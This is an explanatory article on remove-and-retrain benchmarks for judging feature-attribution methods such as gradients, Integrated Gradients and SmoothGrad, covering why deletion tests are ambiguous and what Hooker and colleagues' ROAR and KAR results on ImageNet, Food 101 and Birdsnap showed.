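# Remove-and-retrain benchmarks for feature attribution

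## Feature attribution and the problem with deletion tests

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often give conflicting scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

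Remove-and-retrain benchmarks are experiments meant to show which attribution scores to trust. The experimenter deletes the highest-scored features from a whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the procedure to address a flaw in the deletion test, an older method that takes less compute.

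### A heatmap without an answer key

An image classifier is typically a neural network that computes a class score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use a photograph containing both a tiger cat and a boxer dog. Applying an attribution method to the "tiger cat" score produces an attribution map, which is the full set of importance scores for that photograph. The map becomes a heatmap when it is drawn in colour over the photograph. In their example, the hot area covers the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

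A plausible heatmap is persuasive but weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from common methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output.

A human cannot supply the right answer by outlining the cat either, because the outline marks where the cat is and the network may have used something else. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with an older type of classifier on photographs of boats. The two did about equally well (average precision of 77% and 71%), but the heatmaps for the deep network lay mostly on the boats, while those for the older classifier lay mostly on the water below them. A grader using outlines of boats would mark the second set of heatmaps as wrong, though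 they may accurately show that the classifier recognises boats by their surroundings. The evidence for this comes from the heatmaps themselves, so it cannot be used to check them. Hooker and colleagues point out that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. It is separate from plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what a person would have pointed to.

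### The attribution methods

The simplest method is the input gradient. If $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on image $x$, the gradient $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which that score changes as pixel $i$ changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies the method by analogy with a linear model, where the size of each pixel's weight is its importance. Near any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient.

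Guided backpropagation modifies ordinary backpropagation, which computes the gradient by working backwards through the network, layer by layer, from the class score to the pixels. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) added a rule that sets negative signals to zero at each rectified linear unit (a unit that passes on positive values and blocks negative ones), which leaves only the paths that raise the output. The resulting pictures are sharp, but Adebayo and colleagues found that they did not change when random numbers replaced the network's learned weights, which makes it doubtful that they explain that network.

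Integrated Gradients addresses a weakness of the plain gradient, which is that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$. Their method picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any feature (usually a black image), and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

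$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all features add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. However, the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if it belongs to a black ball that the network has correctly recognised.

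Three further methods combine maps from noisy copies of the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed in *SmoothGrad* that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a human. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and takes the mean. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores in each map before taking the mean. Hooker and colleagues describe it as unpublished but the default in the public SmoothGrad code. VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean. All three can start from the plain gradient or from another method such as Integrated Gradients.

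SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are closely related. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes VarGrad as the mean of the squared gradients minus the square of the mean gradient, which is SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of SmoothGrad. If a pixel's gradient is +2 in half of the noisy copies and −2 in the other half, SmoothGrad scores it 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both score it 4. If the gradient is 2 in every copy, the pixel gets 2 from SmoothGrad, 4 from SmoothGrad-Squared and 0 from VarGrad.

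Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It takes the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, small grids that each record where in the image some learned pattern occurs, and weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. It then adds the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, so enlarging it to the size of the image gives a smooth blob with no fine detail.

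### Negative scores

Several of these methods can give a feature a negative score. In a method that divides the output among the features, such as Integrated Gradients, a negative score means the feature lowered the class score and so counts as evidence against the class. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows a handwritten 3 with its features scored for the class 9. The gap at the upper left gets a negative score because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop. The gap at the lower left gets a positive score, since a 9 has no stroke there.

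In a plain gradient map, a negative value means only that making the pixel brighter would lower the class score. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a dark ball on a bright background, where the gradient on the ball would be negative even though the ball is what the network has recognised. For this reason, many users take absolute values of gradient maps. Doing so changes the ranking of pixels by moving the strongest evidence against a class from the bottom to near the top.

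### The deletion test

Without an answer key, a tester can still check a consequence. If a heatmap has found the pixels that the network relied on, destroying those pixels should hurt the network's prediction more than destroying others. Samek and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure for images:

1. Take a trained classifier and an image, and compute a heatmap for the class that the classifier predicts.
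2. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them from most to least relevant according to the heatmap.
3. Overwrite the top square with random pixel values, run the unchanged classifier on the damaged image, and record its score for the original class.
4. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier damage in place, and continue for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.
5. Average the fall in the score over all steps and over many images (they used 5,040 per dataset).
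6. Repeat the whole test with the squares in random order, as a baseline.

The average in the fifth step is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ squares and $L$ for the number of squares,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big(S_c(x^{(0)}) - S_c(x^{(k)})\Big)\right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the mean over images. If a score starts at 10 and drops to 7, 4 and 4 over three steps, the falls are 0, 3, 6 and 6, and the AOPC is 3.75. A random order that took the score to 9, 9 and 8 would get 1.

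Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap on three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three. Maps based on the plain gradient did worst, and on SUN397 they did worse than random order. The test requires no human labels or training, and it queries the same network that the heatmap is meant to explain.

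### Why a fall in accuracy is ambiguous

Later versions of the test often fill the deleted pixels with a constant, such as the average colour of the dataset. Sarpong and Commey note that the average image in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is a uniform grey. The network therefore has to classify photographs with grey holes in them, although its training photographs had none.

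Deletion tests introduce distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Training helps a network perform well on inputs like those in the training set but guarantees little about others. A patch of flat grey has its own edges and texture, and the network may respond to these in ways unrelated to the content the patch replaced. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that the score may drop because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They tried other empirical tests, but none could separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the data, so they justified their method with axioms instead.

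Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a widely used image network that correctly classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. It is impossible to tell from this drop alone whether the remaining 10% of pixels held too little information or the network could not handle mostly grey images.

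The random baseline only partly solves this problem. Both orders damage the same number of pixels, but two methods that delete equal numbers of pixels still leave holes of different shapes in different places. One may remove a solid block and the other scattered dots, and there is no reason to expect both to disrupt the network equally. The choice of filling also matters. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports a deletion test between a Grad-CAM map and a map from RISE, a method that scores pixels by covering random parts of the image. Changing only the image used as filling reversed which map won. The demonstration used a single class, flamingo, so it does not show how often such reversals happen. But the maps and the network were the same both times, so a test that measured only the maps should have given the same result.

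### Information and the coin

The deletion test is ambiguous because it mixes how well one particular network handles the damaged image with how much information the image still contains about the correct label. The standard measure of the second quantity is mutual information, the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ beforehand and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. For example, suppose $Y$ is the result of a fair coin flip, which has one bit of uncertainty, and $X$ is a friend's report of the result. If the friend sees the coin and reports it truthfully, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If the friend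 guesses without seeing the coin, the report doesn't reduce the uncertainty and the mutual information is zero. If the friend is wrong 11% of the time, the mutual information is about half a bit.

If a second truthful friend repeats the report, the two reports together still carry one bit, so no information is lost if either one is removed. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

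For images, $Y$ is the label and $X$ is the pixels left after deletion. The definition does not involve a network. The remaining pixels may fully determine the label even if a network trained on intact photographs predicts it incorrectly. A network trained on images with deleted pixels would be more likely to use the remaining ones correctly, so Hooker and colleagues proposed training a new network after the deletion.

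## The remove-and-retrain procedure of 2018 and the case for retraining

Sara Hooker, Dumitru Erhan, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and Been Kim of Google Brain posted their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in June 2018. They presented an early version at a workshop in Stockholm as *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018) and the full paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2019.

### The procedure

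ROAR starts from a trained classifier and an attribution method. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (species of birds) and Food 101 (dishes). The steps are:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in both the training set and the test set, each time for the class that the classifier predicts. In ImageNet this means 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images.
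2. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top $t$ per cent of pixels in each image with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value of the dataset. Make a separate copy of the dataset for each $t$ (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90).
4. Train a new network of the same architecture on each modified training set, starting from random weights. The labels stay as they were.
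5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the test images, modified in the same way.
6. Carry out steps 4 and 5 five times and average the results, because each training run produces a slightly different network.
7. Do the same for two control rankings, one random and one from a Sobel edge filter.

The record of which pixels step 3 removes from an image is the mask. If $m_i$ is 1 for a removed pixel and 0 for any other, and $c$ is the channel mean, the modified image is

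$$x'_i = (1-m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,c$$

Lower accuracy in step 5 counts in favour of the attribution method. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 retrained on images with a random half of their pixels removed reaches 69.13% accuracy. At the same $t$, an attribution method would beat the random ranking if it lowered accuracy to 60%, but would do worse than random if accuracy stayed at 72%.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives pseudo-code for the procedure. If the training step is left out and the original network's weights are kept, the procedure becomes a deletion test, which needs only the test images. Another difference is that ROAR removes single pixels, whereas Samek and colleagues overwrote 9-by-9 squares.

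The paper also includes the reverse test, KAR ("keep and retrain"), which keeps the top $t$ per cent and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. For a random ranking, keeping 10% and removing 90% are the same operation, so the difference between the two results gives a rough idea of the noise in the procedure. Hooker and colleagues report accuracies of 63.60% and 63.53% on ImageNet, but 37.24% and 38.12% on Birdsnap. A one-point gap between two methods on Birdsnap would therefore mean little.

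### The two controls

The random control marks each pixel for removal with a fixed probability, regardless of the image. The Sobel control uses the image but not the network. It runs a small fixed filter over the image to estimate how sharply brightness changes at each point, so edges get high scores.

Neither control ranking uses the network's weights. An attribution method uses them to find what the network relied on, so it should find more of the useful pixels than either control. Hooker and colleagues therefore treat the controls as a minimum that every attribution method should beat, though in their 2019 results most did not.

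Random removal measures how far accuracy falls merely because fewer pixels are left. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results, the Sobel filter is easier to beat than random removal at every removal level, even though outlines hold much of what makes an object recognisable. With half of the pixels gone, retrained accuracy is 71.61% for the Sobel ranking and 69.13% for the random one. The Sobel control is still useful because some attribution maps resemble the output of an edge detector, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that looking at the pictures is not enough to tell the two apart. If a method does no better than the Sobel filter, its maps may show little more than the edges in the photograph.

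### Why the filling requires a new model

Filling a pixel with a constant erases it only if the network treats the constant as no evidence for any class. Hooker and colleagues argue that the constant must be independent of the label and must occur in the training data. Ordinary photographs do not contain such filled-in regions, so a network trained only on them may treat a grey patch as evidence for a particular class.

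Retraining meets the second condition. Grey pixels now appear in the training images of every class, so their colour does not help predict the label, and the new network can learn to ignore it. The original network approximates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given an intact image $x$, but the deletion test uses it as if it approximated $p(y \mid x')$, where $x'$ is the modified image. A network trained on modified images does approximate $p(y \mid x')$.

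The argument for retraining addresses the colour that replaces removed pixels but not the pixels' positions. If an attribution method removes pixels in different places for different classes, the retrained model can infer the label from the shape of the removed regions. Researchers studied this problem in 2022.

There is a similar argument in statistics. A common way to measure a variable's importance is to shuffle its values among the rows of a table and see how much a model's error grows. Shuffling can create combinations that never occur in reality, such as a six-year-old with a pension, and the model has to extrapolate to them. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) is subtitled "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model".

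Researchers still usually choose ROAR because it controls for distribution shift. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness for this reason. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the same reason for testing its new attribution method with ROAR on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Removing half the pixels according to the new method lowered accuracy after retraining to about 30%, well below the figures for competing methods. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) accepts that retraining reduces distribution shift but argues that ROAR's rankings of methods contradict theoretical expectations.

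### Accuracy with and without retraining

The main evidence for retraining is how much accuracy it restores. These are Hooker and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with pixels removed at random and a new network trained at each level:

| Pixels removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 76.68% |
| 10% | 72.65% |
| 30% | 71.02% |
| 50% | 69.13% |
| 70% | 67.06% |
| 90% | 63.53% |
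| 99% | 45.40% |

With 90% of pixels removed, the original network's accuracy is 0.5%, a loss of 76 percentage points. The retrained network reaches 63.53%, a loss of 13 points. The remaining pixels must therefore hold enough information for an accuracy of at least 63.53%, so missing information cannot explain most of the original network's fall. A better network might reach a higher accuracy with the same pixels.

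The result is stable. The paper gives a spread of 0.13 points (a standard deviation or similar measure) for the five runs, and the workshop version reported an average of 63.71% over a separate set of runs. The same contrast appears when attribution methods choose the pixels. In the workshop version, Hooker and colleagues tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and the unretrained network lost far more accuracy than the retrained one at every level of removal.

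A network can classify images from so few pixels because photographs are redundant. ResNet-50 normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so randomly removing 90% of the pixels leaves about 5,000 scattered evenly over the picture, and the missing ones are often easy to guess from the rest.

These figures show that the deletion test greatly exaggerates how much information a removal destroys. They do not show that the test ranks attribution methods wrongly, because it could exaggerate by the same amount for every method. Showing that the ranking is wrong requires a case where the correct ranking is known.

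### The artificial dataset

Hooker and colleagues constructed such a case. Each example in their artificial dataset has 16 features, of which four carry information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label depends on the sign of $z$, a random number drawn afresh for each example. The vector $a$ sets how strongly each feature carries $z$, and only its first four entries are nonzero. The second random number, $\eta$, is unrelated to the label, but the vector $d$ spreads it over all 16 features. The last term adds a little more noise. All random values come from a standard normal distribution, and $a$ and $d$ stay fixed for the whole dataset. Because the formula divides $z$ by 10 but not $\eta$, the disturbance in an informative feature is typically about ten times as large as the signal.

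They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in three orders: correct, random and the reverse of correct. The reversed order, which is the worst possible ranking, removes the 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) first.

Accuracy under the worst ranking starts to fall early if the model is not retrained, so a deletion test would count in favor of a ranking that is exactly backwards. With retraining, accuracy does not fall until 75% of the features have been removed and removal reaches the informative ones.

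Removing features that contain no information about the label can make a model perform worse. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper with three of the same authors, showed that the weights of a linear model depend largely on the disturbance that the model has to cancel. A feature that contains only the disturbance therefore helps, because the model can subtract it from the others.

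A smaller example with three features shows how this works:

$$x_1 = z + 10\eta, \qquad x_2 = 2z + 10\eta, \qquad x_3 = 10\eta$$

$x_3$ alone is useless for predicting the label, but $(x_2 - x_3)/2$ equals $z$ exactly. This weighted sum is less sensitive to small independent errors in the features than any other that recovers $z$, so a model fitted to slightly noisy data would come close to it. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = -0.3$, the three features are −2, −1 and −3, and the model's output is 1, which has the correct sign. Replacing $x_3$ with its mean, 0, changes the output to −0.5, and the model gets the label wrong. A model retrained on $x_1$ and $x_2$ can use $x_2 - x_1$ instead, which also equals 1.

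The retrained model recovers because the two informative features together are enough to cancel the disturbance, as are the four in the larger dataset. With only one informative feature, retraining would not help. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, discuss the case $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $x_1 - x_2$ gives $z$. Once $x_2$ is removed, no model can separate $z$ from $\eta$ using $x_1$ alone.

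A feature like $x_2$, which improves predictions although it has no statistical association with the label, is called a suppressor variable. Wilming and colleagues also analyzed a more general version, where the noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and the noise in $x_1$ has standard deviation $s_1$. Deleting $x_2$ without retraining raises the expected squared error by $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$, where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling constant. The deletion test therefore assigns some importance to $x_2$ whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

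Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make the same objection to a group of tests that includes ROAR. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model needs a patient's age to interpret the reading. Removing age makes the predictions worse, so an attribution method that scores age highly will look faithful.

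Whether that is an error depends on what importance means. Haufe and colleagues want an important feature to have a statistical association with the label, and age has none. But if faithfulness concerns what the model relied on, the high score for age is correct. In the artificial dataset, the original linear model likewise used the 12 uninformative features to cancel $\eta$, so removing them caused its early loss of accuracy. The ROAR curve stayed flat because the information about the label survived their removal. The experiment therefore supports ROAR more as a test of where the information is in the data than as a test of what a given model uses.

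### How to read a result

Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they test is not the one that produced the attribution maps, but they argue that its accuracy is still meaningful, especially when compared with the random baseline. They give three possible interpretations of that accuracy.

If accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model, and the attribution method did well. In practice, the fall has to exceed the one from random removal, which lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 4 to 13 points as $t$ goes from 10 to 90.

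If accuracy holds, one possibility is that the removed inputs were useless to the model, even if they were informative in a way it could not exploit. For example, a disease might be common among people with very high or very low values of some measurement and rare in between. A linear model with that measurement as its only input cannot represent this pattern. The retrained model has the same limitation, so removing the measurement does not reduce its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues regard this as the right outcome.

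The other possibility is that the removed information was redundant. An anonymous reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper wrote that "if redundant information remains, the retrained model will find it and use it". Accuracy may then stay level until every copy of the information is gone. Hooker and colleagues address this by measuring accuracy at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop.

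Suppose a table has 16 columns, and two of them are identical copies of the only useful measurement. A correct ranking puts both copies at the top. Removing the first does not change accuracy, and removing the second reduces it to chance, with 14 columns still in place. A random order would remove both copies in its first two steps only once in 120 times, so the early drop would distinguish the correct ranking from a random one.

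In photographs, a pixel usually has many partial copies around it, and accuracy declines gradually as up to 90% of pixels are removed at random, with no single point at which the last copy disappears. A flat stretch in a ROAR curve on ImageNet could therefore mean that the removed pixels were useless or that they were replaceable. The random baseline helps because removing random pixels also leaves many partial copies behind. If removing a method's top pixels reduces accuracy less than removing the same number of random ones, the top pixels were less useful or easier to replace.

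### Models that ignore some of their inputs

Hooker and colleagues make an exception for models that use only some of the available features. Their example is a decision stump, a classifier that predicts from a single test. When features are redundant, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible ranking.

For example, suppose a table has columns A, B, C and D, where A and D both equal the label and B and C are noise. For a decision stump that tests only A, the correct attribution gives A a positive score and the other three columns zero. If ties are broken alphabetically, the columns are removed in the order A, B, C, D. Once A is gone, a retrained stump uses D and remains perfect until D is removed last. A random order removes both A and D within the first three removals half of the time. It therefore does more damage on average, and ROAR would rate it above the correct attribution.

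Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the inputs that the model ignores, before any retraining. In the example, B, C and D would be blank from the start, and accuracy would fall to chance as soon as A was removed. They give the same advice for models trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty that can push the weights of less useful features to exactly zero. As another remedy, they suggest in their appendix recomputing the attributions after each round of retraining. The second stump tests D, so D would then rank first and be removed next. Researchers tried this kind of recomputation in 2021.

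The warning puzzled two reviewers. One asked whether the procedure had to change for a model with L1 regularisation, and the other asked whether the ResNet-50 in the experiments had used it. In the published paper, Hooker and colleagues answer that deep networks and ordinary linear models do not have the problem, and they explain in the appendix that these models allow every feature to contribute to a prediction.

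But a feature that can contribute may still contribute very little. If a deep network depends on A and gives D almost no weight, a correct attribution will rank D near the bottom, and a retrained network can switch to D just as the stump did. Hooker and colleagues state that their experiments show recomputation is unnecessary for deep networks, but they also state that the experiments were too large to include it, so they had no results with recomputation to compare.

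## The 2019 results: most methods did no better than random removal

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three basic attribution methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, and Integrated Gradients with a black image as its baseline. They also combined each of these with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which makes 12 methods. Including further variants, such as squaring the scores without averaging them, they counted 18.

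With 18 methods, five levels of removal and two tests (ROAR and KAR), each of the three photograph collections needed 180 modified copies, or 540 altogether.

### Accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed

These are the ROAR scores at the highest level of removal. The last three rows are for methods that start from the plain gradient.

| Ranking used for removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
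| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad | 70.10% | 83.14% | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

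A better attribution method should lower accuracy more, but all three basic methods lowered it less than random removal did. On ImageNet, removing 90% of pixels at random lowered accuracy to 63.53%, while removing the 90% that Integrated Gradients scored highest lowered it only to 68.20%. A network therefore learned more from the tenth of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked least important than from a tenth picked at random. The basic methods also lowered accuracy less than the Sobel filter did.

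The gaps are too large to come from variation between training runs. On ImageNet, the basic methods trail random removal by 3 to 7 percentage points, while the spread between runs with random removal is only 0.13 points. The gaps are wider on Food 101 (7 to 13 points) and widest on Birdsnap (18 to 22 points).

A ranking unrelated to the content of the photographs would tie with random removal. A ranking that does consistently worse must be related to the useful information in some way, but with too much of that information near the bottom, which is odder than simply failing to find the important pixels.

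Hooker and colleagues write that random removal did more damage than the basic methods at every level, but their full scores show one exception. When 10% of the pixels are removed, guided backpropagation does slightly more damage than random removal on all three datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy is 72.29% with guided backpropagation and 72.65% with random removal. By the 30% level, guided backpropagation does less damage than random removal on all three datasets.

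The basic methods were also hard to tell apart. With half of the ImageNet pixels removed, accuracy after retraining was between 70.97% and 72.03% for all of them. Even the order of the gradient and Integrated Gradients is uncertain, because at 90% removal Integrated Gradients did slightly better in the 2018 workshop version (67.52% against 67.76%) but worse in the later results (68.20% against 66.75%).

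### Averaging and squaring

Hooker and colleagues ran SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies of each image, which takes about 15 times as much computation as the basic method alone. On ImageNet at 90% removal, averaging over the copies made two of the three basic methods worse. Accuracy after retraining, where lower is better, rose from 66.75% to 70.10% for the gradient and from 68.20% to 69.77% for Integrated Gradients. Averaging improved guided backpropagation, lowering accuracy from 70.38% to 64.93%, but it still did not beat random removal.

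The other two datasets give more extreme results. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad on gradients ranked most important lowered the retrained network's accuracy by only 1.4 points on Food 101 and 1.6 points on Birdsnap.

Squaring the scores of a single map helped a little, moving results from slightly worse than random removal to slightly better. In the workshop version, the squared gradient lowered ImageNet accuracy to 62.31% at 90% removal, compared with 67.76% for the ordinary gradient and 63.71% for random removal. Squaring improved guided backpropagation by 8.43 points.

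Squaring discards only the sign of each score, so it ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. If four pixels have scores of +3, +1, −2 and −5, ROAR would normally remove them in that order. After squaring, the scores are 9, 1, 4 and 25, so ROAR removes the −5 pixel first and the +1 pixel last. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the magnitude of a score "may be far more telling of feature importance than direction" and that evidence against a class may matter as much as evidence for it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* later based its main criticism of ROAR on negative scores.

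### Why two methods succeeded

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal at every removal level on all three datasets, whichever basic method they were applied to. At 90% removal on ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared applied to Integrated Gradients was the weakest of the six combinations, lowering accuracy to 29.41%. The best basic method to start from was the gradient on ImageNet and guided backpropagation on Birdsnap, where accuracy fell to about 5%.

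SmoothGrad-Squared's two steps, squaring and averaging, work better together than the sum of their separate effects would predict. In the workshop version, at 90% removal on ImageNet, averaging the gradients alone raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and squaring them alone lowered it by 5.5 points. Squaring each noisy map and then averaging lowered it by 57 points, to 10.79%.

VarGrad, which is SmoothGrad-Squared without the contribution of the mean gradient, does about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. The useful part of SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore probably the variance of a pixel's gradient between noisy copies of the image. But nothing in the definition of the variance explains why it should identify the pixels that a new network needs.

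Hooker and colleagues observed that the two methods tend to remove whole objects. An anonymous reviewer complained that the paper did not otherwise explain how these methods differ from the others or why the others are so alike. In the workshop version, Hooker and colleagues had called the large gain from averaging squared maps "an important open research question".

The scores of the two best methods are uncertain. In the workshop version, SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients had an accuracy of 10.78% at 90% removal, with a spread of 7.85 points over three runs, about 60 times the spread for random removal. The difference in the later results between SmoothGrad-Squared (11.09%) and VarGrad (10.41%) is therefore too small to show which is better. Since the remaining pixels were the same in every run, the large spread also suggests that the score depends partly on how well each training run went.

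### Conclusions and objections

In the workshop version of their paper, Hooker and colleagues reported that several methods were "less accurate than a random assignment of feature importance". They connected this with the many redundant pixels in photographs, and said the basic methods were "no better than a random guess at identifying them".

They tested only one network architecture and chose methods that had open-source code and were easy to run on it. They warned against treating Integrated Gradients as representative of all methods that divide the output among the features, and gave a similar warning about guided backpropagation and its relatives. They invited others to test more methods.

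The results could reflect a weakness in the attribution methods or in the test, and the reviewers disagreed about which. One wrote that ROAR was "generally unable to discriminate the quality of different saliency methods", apart from the two successful ones, and wanted the authors to find out why. Another found the experiments thorough but noted that the paper uses ROAR to judge methods and "doesn't really evaluate ROAR itself". The acceptance note describes the paper as "discussed extensively and controversially".

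Two reviewers asked for a coarse method such as Grad-CAM. All the methods in the paper score individual pixels, and the reviewers suspected that the texture of a map might affect its result whether or not the map was right.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) included such a comparison on CIFAR-10. When Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy after retraining did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. These results agree with Hooker and colleagues' findings on the basic methods and support the reviewers' guess about coarse ones, which later work on blurred maps developed further.

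The basic methods do sometimes beat random removal, however. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) summarises each ROAR curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. On one dataset, random removal scored 0.366, the gradient 0.346, SmoothGrad 0.258 and guided backpropagation 0.140. On another, all three methods beat random removal by wider margins. The worse-than-random result therefore depends on the dataset or on details of the procedure, and is not a general fact about gradients.

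Researchers nevertheless adopted the test quickly. Song and colleagues list 11 papers that used ROAR to compare attribution methods. Methods that did well on ROAR also became standard baselines. For example, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) compared its new method with SmoothGrad-Squared because SmoothGrad-Squared had performed well on ROAR.

### Keeping the top pixels

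Hooker and colleagues reported their KAR results, where higher accuracy is better, in an appendix. Keeping the top 10% is a natural counterpart to removing the top 90%, which leaves the bottom 10%. In both cases, the new network has a tenth of the pixels to learn from:

| Ranking | ImageNet, top tenth | ImageNet, bottom tenth | Birdsnap, top tenth | Birdsnap, bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% | 37.24% | 38.12% |
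| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% | 57.51% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% | 62.64% | 60.30% |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 70.98% | 69.77% | 65.36% | 64.54% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25% | 11.09% | 55.32% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad on gradients | 53.38% | 10.41% | 55.03% | 9.23% |

On ImageNet, KAR largely reverses the ROAR order. Integrated Gradients does worse than random in ROAR but beats it by almost 7 points in KAR. VarGrad on gradients has the best ROAR score but the worst KAR score, 10 points below random. Across all 12 methods and two controls, the rank correlation between accuracy on the top tenth and accuracy on the bottom tenth is 0.91. If the two tests agreed, methods with high accuracy on the top tenth would have low accuracy on the bottom tenth, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

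The 53.38% figure may be a fluke. SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients produces a very similar ranking but gets 63.25%, and the two methods are within a tenth of a point of each other at every other KAR level on ImageNet. Even 63.25% is no better than random, though, so the reversal doesn't depend on the 53.38% result.

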